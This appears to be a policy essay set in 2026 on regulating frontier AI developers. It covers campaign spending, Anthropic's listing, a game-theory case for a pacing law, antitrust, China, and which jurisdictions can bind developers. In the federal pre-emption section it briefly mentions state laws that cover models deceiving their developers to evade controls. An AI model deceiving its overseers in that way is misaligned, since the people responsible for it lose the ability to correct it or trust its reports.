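Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. In the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

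The campaign against Bores may have kept the author of a safety law out of Congress, but it did not replace him with an opponent of such laws. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him. The effect on other legislators is less clear. A legislator considering sponsoring a similar bill now knows that it could attract $8 million of opposition and $15 million of support.

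The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reports that the most the industry spent in such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress.

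Fairshake did little better. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that such groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid.

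Still, election results are a poor measure of the industry's influence, because most bills die in committee and legislators can quietly drop a clause to avoid trouble. The industry can probably delay and weaken a law more easily than it can choose who writes it. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate, but President Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

### When voters own the shares

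Listing could give the companies political support that they don't have to pay for. Pension and index funds hold listed shares for millions of people who didn't choose the individual stocks. If a safety law lowered a developer's value, those people's savings would fall, and they might vote against the legislators who passed it.

For most voters the loss would be small. Suppose someone has $80,000 in an index fund, frontier developers make up a tenth of the fund, and a law lowers the value of their shares by 15%. The saver loses $1,200. Ordinary market swings can cost far more. According to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), the S&P 500 was briefly more than 11% below its peak in November, which would have cost the same saver about $8,800. The richest tenth of American households also own close to nine-tenths of all shares by value. But those households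 have disproportionate influence because they give more to campaigns.

State governments have a financial interest in share prices because their pension funds own stock. California also taxes employees' gains on their company's stock, and Facebook's 2012 listing brought the state more than $1 billion in tax revenue. California's legislators would therefore have to consider the state's budget before they stopped a model that investors were counting on.

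So far voters have shown little interest in protecting AI companies' share prices. On election day they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports, although most index-fund savers already owned shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. This evidence is indirect, because a voter can oppose a data centre nearby and still want the company to build it somewhere else. The votes also took place 16 days before Anthropic's listing.

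### Anthropic's share price on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), he called for a federal law that would let the government block releases and internal training. He also said Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

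Anthropic's shares may have risen for reasons other than investors welcoming the prospect of regulation. Technology shares rose generally, and Alphabet gained 7.35% after analysts praised one of its models. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, mentions news that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption, and buying by investors who thought the shares were cheap after they fell below the offer price. Anthropic's shares had also gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

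Economists estimate an event's effect on a share price by subtracting the return they would have expected without it from the actual return. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares usually moved twice as much as the index, about 13 percentage points of the gain would remain unexplained. But the shares had traded on only seven days, too few to show how they usually moved. If their daily returns had a standard deviation of 8%, a move of 13 points or more in either direction would happen by chance on roughly one day in ten.

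Even a perfect measurement would reveal little about what investors thought of the law. If the law would reduce Anthropic's value by 20%, and the essay raised its chance of passing by two percentage points, the shares should fall by only 0.4%, which nobody would notice on a day like this. The price does show that the head of a listed developer can ask for binding limits and announce a delay of at least six weeks without the shares collapsing. This gives executives a weaker excuse for saying that their investors would never tolerate such a request.

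### What the leaders of rival developers said in September

Developers may also want a law for selfish reasons. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had, not that training should halt.

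His two main reasons were the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

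Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered them. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They write that the leaders think AI is advancing too quickly but say no company can risk holding back alone.

Executives risk very little by agreeing in public. Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected the idea two days later, and neither Altman nor Musk defended it in the days that followed. But their claim that they can't slow down alone is plausible even if they were mostly protecting their reputations.

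### Why one law could suit two rivals

Suppose two developers compete for business worth $200 billion. If both race or both slow down, they split it equally. If only one races, it gets $150 billion and the other gets $50 billion. Each developer that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would leave both companies worthless. The table gives each company's expected value in billions of dollars.

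| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 100, B 100 | A 45, B 135 |
| **A races** | A 135, B 45 | A 80, B 80 |

If B slows down, A expects 90% of $150 billion by racing, or $135 billion, which is $35 billion more than it would get by slowing down too. If B races, A is again $35 billion better off racing. B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and expect $80 billion each, although each would have $100 billion if both slowed down.

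A law would change the outcome if it made the expected penalty for racing larger than $35 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $70 billion. Each company would gain $20 billion from the law, so its shareholders should want it even if they didn't care about harm to anyone else.

The companies must also agree about the danger and about how they would fare in a race. Suppose slowing down costs them some sales, so that each would be worth $85 billion under the law, which is still more than the $80 billion each would expect from a race. A developer that thought the risk was half as large would expect $90 billion from a race and oppose the law. So would a developer that expected to win three-quarters of the business, because it would expect $120 billion from a race. Differences like these could help explain why people in the same industry fund super PACs on opposite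 sides.

### Why the companies can't just agree among themselves

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to hold back better products is an obvious target. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the consumers may well lose. But plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, which gives companies a strong reason to be careful.

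AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the theory that low bids led to dangerous work.

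A statute mostly avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to comply with the law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, rivals have also generally been free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. In 1969, cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress gave them an antitrust exemption. Congress instead banned the advertisements from 1971, and the companies saved a great deal of money on advertising.

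Legislators should still be wary of what the companies ask for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a rule that slowed everyone equally could protect its lead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still be good, but rivals and independent experts should have at least as much say as the company in drafting it.

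### Competition with China

A law that suited every American developer would still not bind Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept racing, the danger would remain and the United States might lose its lead. Grech reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's first essay on this ground and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Amodei also thinks a complete pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

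The objection that a rule would let China catch up is more serious the longer the rule would delay American developers. If they are eight months ahead and a testing requirement delays them by two months, they are still six months ahead. If a law stops them for two years, they lose the lead. Opponents can raise this objection to any rule, so legislators should ask them how many weeks a particular rule would delay development.

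The American lead may also shrink by less than the length of the delay. Chinese developers learn from American models by reading published research and training on the models' answers, and spies could steal the weights. Slower American progress gives them less to copy. Better security also makes copying harder, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining partly to improve security. US export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei would keep, also slow Chinese developers. And building a very capable model first has little value if nobody knows how to control it.

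An agreement with China would more fully answer the objection about competition with China. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. A limit on training would be harder to verify than a count of missiles, however. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but he considers more ambitious agreements unlikely. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against rules on reporting, testing and security, but a strong one against a long halt that China does not join.

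### When the government wants fewer limits

Premise 5 also assumes that governments want more restraint than companies do, which is not always true. In 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, but it did not allow the department to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day.

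Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) traces the conflict to the company's decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington.

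The dispute concerned how a customer could use a finished model, so a government that behaved this way might still support safety tests for new ones. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside the companies. But the dispute exposes a weakness in Bostrom's two vetoes, because one party punished the other for using its veto. Officials had also threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put government contracts first. A frontier AI statute should therefore let officials stop a model but not order its developer to remove safeguards.

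## Which jurisdictions can make rules that bind

Premise 5 requires a legislature that can enforce its rules on a developer as well as pass them. That power comes from a connection to the company, and four matter: where it has its legal home, where its people and computers are, where it sells, and where its shares trade.

A company can be incorporated in one place and have its headquarters, data centres and stock listing in others. xAI, SpaceX's AI business, is a Nevada company with its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Its main data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX is a Texas company whose shares trade on Nasdaq.

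### What each connection allows

Suppose a legislature wants an outside inspector to examine every training run above a certain size.

The legislature where a developer is incorporated can make directors liable to shareholders for approving a training run without the required inspection. The developer can avoid this rule by reincorporating elsewhere, which takes a board resolution, a shareholder vote and some paperwork, but doesn't require staff to move.

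A jurisdiction has the most direct power over a developer whose staff or data centres are within its borders. Its legislature can send inspectors to the building, and its courts can order the company to stop, jail an officer who disobeys, or have the police disconnect the machines. This power applies even to a model that the developer never sells. To escape it, the developer would have to move its staff or machines.

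A legislature can ban developers from selling a model in its jurisdiction unless an inspector has examined the model's training, even if that training happens elsewhere. California similarly bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa must change their barns or give up Californian customers. A developer can avoid such a rule by not selling in that jurisdiction.

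A legislature can require a company whose shares trade in its jurisdiction to disclose whether an inspection took place, and can change how the company's board works. In 2002 Congress required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and the rule covers even controlled companies like SpaceX. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges unless US inspectors could check their auditors. China had refused this access for years but granted it in 2022. A developer can escape this kind of rule by staying private, as OpenAI has so far.

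### Delaware and the internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. Without this rule, Anthropic's directors might owe their shareholders one set of duties in California and a conflicting set in New York. California can fine Anthropic for an unsafe test, but it generally can't change the directors' duties to shareholders.

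California has tested the limits of this doctrine. A 2018 law required listed companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, wherever they were incorporated. A state judge struck it down in 2022 on equal protection grounds, which left open how far a state can regulate the board of a company incorporated elsewhere.

Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company, Alphabet and Amazon are all Delaware companies. Delaware's legislature could remove the protection of the business judgment rule from directors who approve a large training run without an outside review. The amendment would be short and would bind these companies wherever they trained their models.

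Delaware has a strong financial reason not to try. Taxes and fees from companies that incorporate there supply about a quarter of its general revenue. A listed company pays at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax, so losing all four of these developers would cost the state at most $1 million a year. The bigger risk is that thousands of other companies might leave too, for fear that they would be regulated next.

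Companies do reincorporate to leave a state's corporate law behind. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. In 2025, Delaware relaxed its rules on controlling shareholders within weeks of reports that Meta was considering leaving. The Delaware Supreme Court also ruled that year, in a case about TripAdvisor, that the business judgment rule ordinarily protects a decision to reincorporate. A founder with most of the votes can therefore approve a move almost alone. A move would be harder at Anthropic, because the board would have to propose it first and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

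Texas and Nevada have attracted companies by protecting directors from suits, so neither is likely to use its power over incorporation for AI safety. Texas has more power through its data centres, including the one at Abilene that serves OpenAI. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Legislators wanted to prevent blackouts, but the law shows that a state can require an off switch for a data centre. The Texas and Nevada legislatures normally meet only every other year, which is slow for regulating AI.

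### California and New York

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, which is also a large market. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. Much of the training happens in data centres elsewhere, which Californian inspectors have no right to enter. But the people who start and supervise the training runs work in California, and the state can regulate what they do.

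New York has fewer developers, but it is the country's financial centre. Most law on listed shares is federal, though a 1921 New York statute lets the attorney general pursue securities fraud without proving intent. The state's new AI office is part of its financial regulator, whose rules have led companies to leave before. When the regulator began requiring licences from cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, Kraken, a large exchange, stopped serving New Yorkers, while its rival Coinbase applied for a licence and got one. Leaving New York would be harder for a frontier developer, because many of the banks and law firms that buy its models are there.

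### What the Constitution forbids states to do

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden that commerce even where Congress has not acted. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that some state AI proposals break this rule. The firm's founders fund the campaign against state AI laws, but the paper acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the rule.

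The most relevant case is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which farmers' groups argued that California's pork law in effect regulated farms in other states. The US Supreme Court held that this alone did not make the law unconstitutional. Courts can still strike down a state law if it favours local businesses or if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits.

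A California law that let companies sell only models whose training an inspector had examined would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, because it would treat developers from San Francisco and Seattle alike. But if the state banned training large models anywhere in the United States, the ban would probably fail because it would cover people who have no dealings with California.

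Pre-emption is the more serious limit. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can specify which state laws it displaces. A court can also infer displacement if nobody could obey both laws, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states. A president can't displace state law by executive order, but a federal agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the authority.

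### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. House Republicans considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill that November (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on it would lose some federal broadband money. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law.

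The Justice Department set up the task force in January. The Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed their March deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) cited this as a reason to doubt how forcefully the administration would follow through. Two Republican members of Congress had asked Commerce to put New York's RAISE Act on its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. There was still no list by 22 June, according to a Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) commentary by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom.

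The campaign's main success came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on 9 April, arguing in part that the law burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case about two weeks later but relied on equal protection instead. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a judge blocked enforcement three days later. In May the governor signed a weaker replacement. No court had decided whether the original law was constitutional, so the commerce argument remains untested in that case.

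In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the year had produced an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute. None of these has displaced the three state frontier laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

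Jung, who supports a national standard, thinks lawsuits are a poor way to get one because each can challenge only one law. He thinks only Congress has the authority to pre-empt state laws broadly. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three frontier laws. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July, when the draft became the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's November revision proposes "floor preemption".

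A federal floor would let stricter state laws stand. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, it would override a state's 15-day deadline but not a 24-hour one.

It won't always be clear which law is stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June federal draft counted safety incidents in which nobody was hurt, most of which state laws leave out. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, which the state laws include. A judge who had to decide which definition protected people better would have no obvious answer. Congress could avoid the problem by letting states add any duty that a developer can obey alongside the federal ones.

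### What Congress could reach

The federal government has all four connections to most frontier developers. It can regulate their training, sales and shares, and it could override Delaware law on directors' duties. It also controls exports of advanced chips, which gives it influence over data centres that American companies build abroad.

The federal government's expertise is less certain. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Commerce Department's testing centre has changed its name twice, and predicts that the new Congress will ask how changes of staff and leadership have affected the centre's capacity and independence. But federal testers have access to classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, which no state office can match.

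Politicians have become much more willing to regulate frontier AI in the past year. Bullock dates the change in the administration to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This policy is very different from the order of December 2025, but without a statute the next president could drop it.

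Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor when Saxena (2026) reported on them in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. WilmerHale's count after the elections, with a few races undecided, gives Democrats 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. That is five short of the 60 Senate votes normally needed to pass a bill and twelve short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A federal law before 2029 will therefore need Republican votes and probably the president's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the elections, though they could bring a federal standard.

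### How European rules spread, and when they don't

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies apply EU rules worldwide without any other government requiring them to. They do so when Europe is too large a market to leave and making two versions of a product costs more than making one. In 2023, Apple gave its new iPhones everywhere the USB-C charging port that EU law required, because building a separate European model would have been inconvenient.

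Some AI rules are likely to spread the same way. If the European Commission required a developer to train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, the developer would probably do it once and sell that model everywhere. A rule requiring better security for the model's weights would also protect every customer.

Rules about timing don't spread well to other jurisdictions. In the earlier example, delaying a model for three months cost Anthropic $1.7 billion. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, delaying the model only there would cost about $340 million, so Anthropic would save nearly $1.4 billion by releasing on time elsewhere. Meta has already done something similar. In 2024 it refused to release image-processing models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but released them in other countries.

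The larger gap is in training, since the AI Act does not cover a model that a developer trains in Virginia and never offers in the EU. The EU could narrow this gap by letting a developer sell models there only if the whole company followed certain rules, such as allowing inspections of all its training. The Act's preamble already takes a similar approach to copyright, under which anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect the Act's copyright rules wherever the training took place. A developer that refused inspections would lose all of its European revenue, which in the example is $3.4 billion a quarter, so even a three-month delay would be cheaper than leaving.

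Such a rule would anger the US government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Europe depends on American chips, so this threat could discourage the Commission more than anything the developers could do.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's inquiries are the first real test of how far the Act reaches. The Commission asked both companies about their security and whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The second question could matter in the case of Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York but has French founders and a large office in Paris.

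The same people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to the narrower theory of the Commission's powers described earlier.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026, but it already has some leverage, since the Act lets it fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. If it opens proceedings, the most useful result would be an early decision on the exemption rather than a large fine that spent years in the courts, because every developer could plan around the decision.

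### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, so Parliament can regulate them directly. Britain has no written constitution that lets judges strike down an act, and no state laws that an act would need to pre-empt. Its AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models.

Britain still has no frontier AI statute, although the government said in July 2024 that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. A British inspector might also find Google's researchers in the country but not the computers they use, since Google's data centres are spread over many countries.

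Britain is an easier market to give up than the EU. When the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users in February 2025 but kept it available in the rest of the world.

### China

Chinese law already requires companies to meet conditions before they offer AI services to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A national standard calls for tests with at least 2,000 questions, on topics from subversion to discrimination. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

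Like the EU's rules, these Chinese rules largely don't cover training, because they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The state has other means of control. State bodies have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Large companies also have Communist Party committees.

Listing abroad has given Chinese companies little protection from regulators at home. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the exchange within a year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. In July 2021, the government also ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, which wiped out most of the market value of several listed firms within days.

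The Chinese state could almost certainly stop a training run at Alibaba if its leaders wanted to. There is much less evidence that they would do so to prevent a catastrophe. An official framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI but is not binding. An amendment to the cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks only in general terms. No Chinese authority appears to have publicly penalised a developer over a frontier risk, though enforcement is secretive and an order to stop might never become known.

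China has almost no hold on American developers through sales, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

### The legislatures compared

| Jurisdiction | Reach | Legal authority | Expertise | Political readiness | Difficulty of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Boards of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon | Strong over directors' duties, weak over training elsewhere | Strong in company law, little in AI | Low: it could lose incorporations | Low: a vote and a filing |
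| Texas | SpaceX's board; large data centres | Strong over both | Good on electricity, little on AI | Low: it competes for companies | Low for a legal home, high for data centres |
| Nevada | xAI's board | Strong over directors' duties | Little in AI | Low, for the same reason | Low |
| California | Staff of most US developers; a large market | Broad, unless Congress pre-empts it | Moderate: it can recruit near the developers | High: it passed the first frontier law | High: staff would have to move, and sales rules would still apply |
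| New York | Sales, finance and some staff | Broad, with the same limits | New AI office inside an experienced regulator | High, though it weakened its own bill | Moderate: some crypto firms left |
| US federal government | All four connections | Broadest, within free speech limits | Potentially the best, but staffing is uncertain | Rising, but a bill needs both parties | Very high |
| European Union | Sales | Clear for models on the market, disputed for internal tests | Growing | High, but open to US pressure | Moderate: a developer can withhold one model cheaply |
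| United Kingdom | DeepMind's staff; a smaller market | Almost unlimited, but unused | High | Low so far | Moderate |
| China | Chinese developers' staff, computers and sales | Almost unlimited in practice | High on content, unclear on frontier risks | High on content, unclear on frontier risks | Very high for Chinese companies |

Only the US federal government could stop a training run at nearly every leading American developer, but it has no statute for doing so. The EU has a statute with strong powers, but it can confidently apply it only to models on its market. California is the US state best placed to make binding rules, and its rules would matter most if Congress did nothing.

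### What would have to move

Developers and their allies often warn that strict laws will drive them away. How believable this is depends on which part of a company the law applies to, because some parts can move far more easily than others.

A company's legal home is the easiest thing for it to move, and its model weights are nearly as portable. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

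Staff are harder to move. Many would have to uproot their families, and those who refused could join a rival nearby, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Tesla, for example, moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. xAI, another Musk company, chose Nevada as its legal home but kept its headquarters in Palo Alto, according to its suit against Colorado.

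Data centres are the hardest to move. One that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $50 billion. Suppose $30 billion of that is chips and other equipment the company could ship, and $20 billion is buildings and power connections it would leave behind. If the law delayed one model a year, costing the company $1.7 billion a year, it would take about twelve years to recover the $20 billion by moving, even if the chips lost no working time in transit. Moving would make sense only to escape a far stricter law, such as a long ban on training.

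A developer leaving the United States would need a federal licence to export advanced chips to many countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked. No other country except China could quickly host a company like OpenAI. A developer that moved would still want American customers, so a law that applied to sales in the United States could still bind it.

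The threat of relocation is more serious over several years. A company doesn't need to move an old data centre if it can build the next one elsewhere, and chips become outdated within about five years. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for a very large site in Abu Dhabi. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying a rule to the company's staff and sales as well as its buildings, so that training abroad doesn't exempt the company.

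A company that moves abroad can also remain subject to its original country's rules. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

Relocation is easiest for someone who does not need the things that keep a listed developer in place, such as shareholders and customers. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on a few racks of chips in any country that will not look for them.
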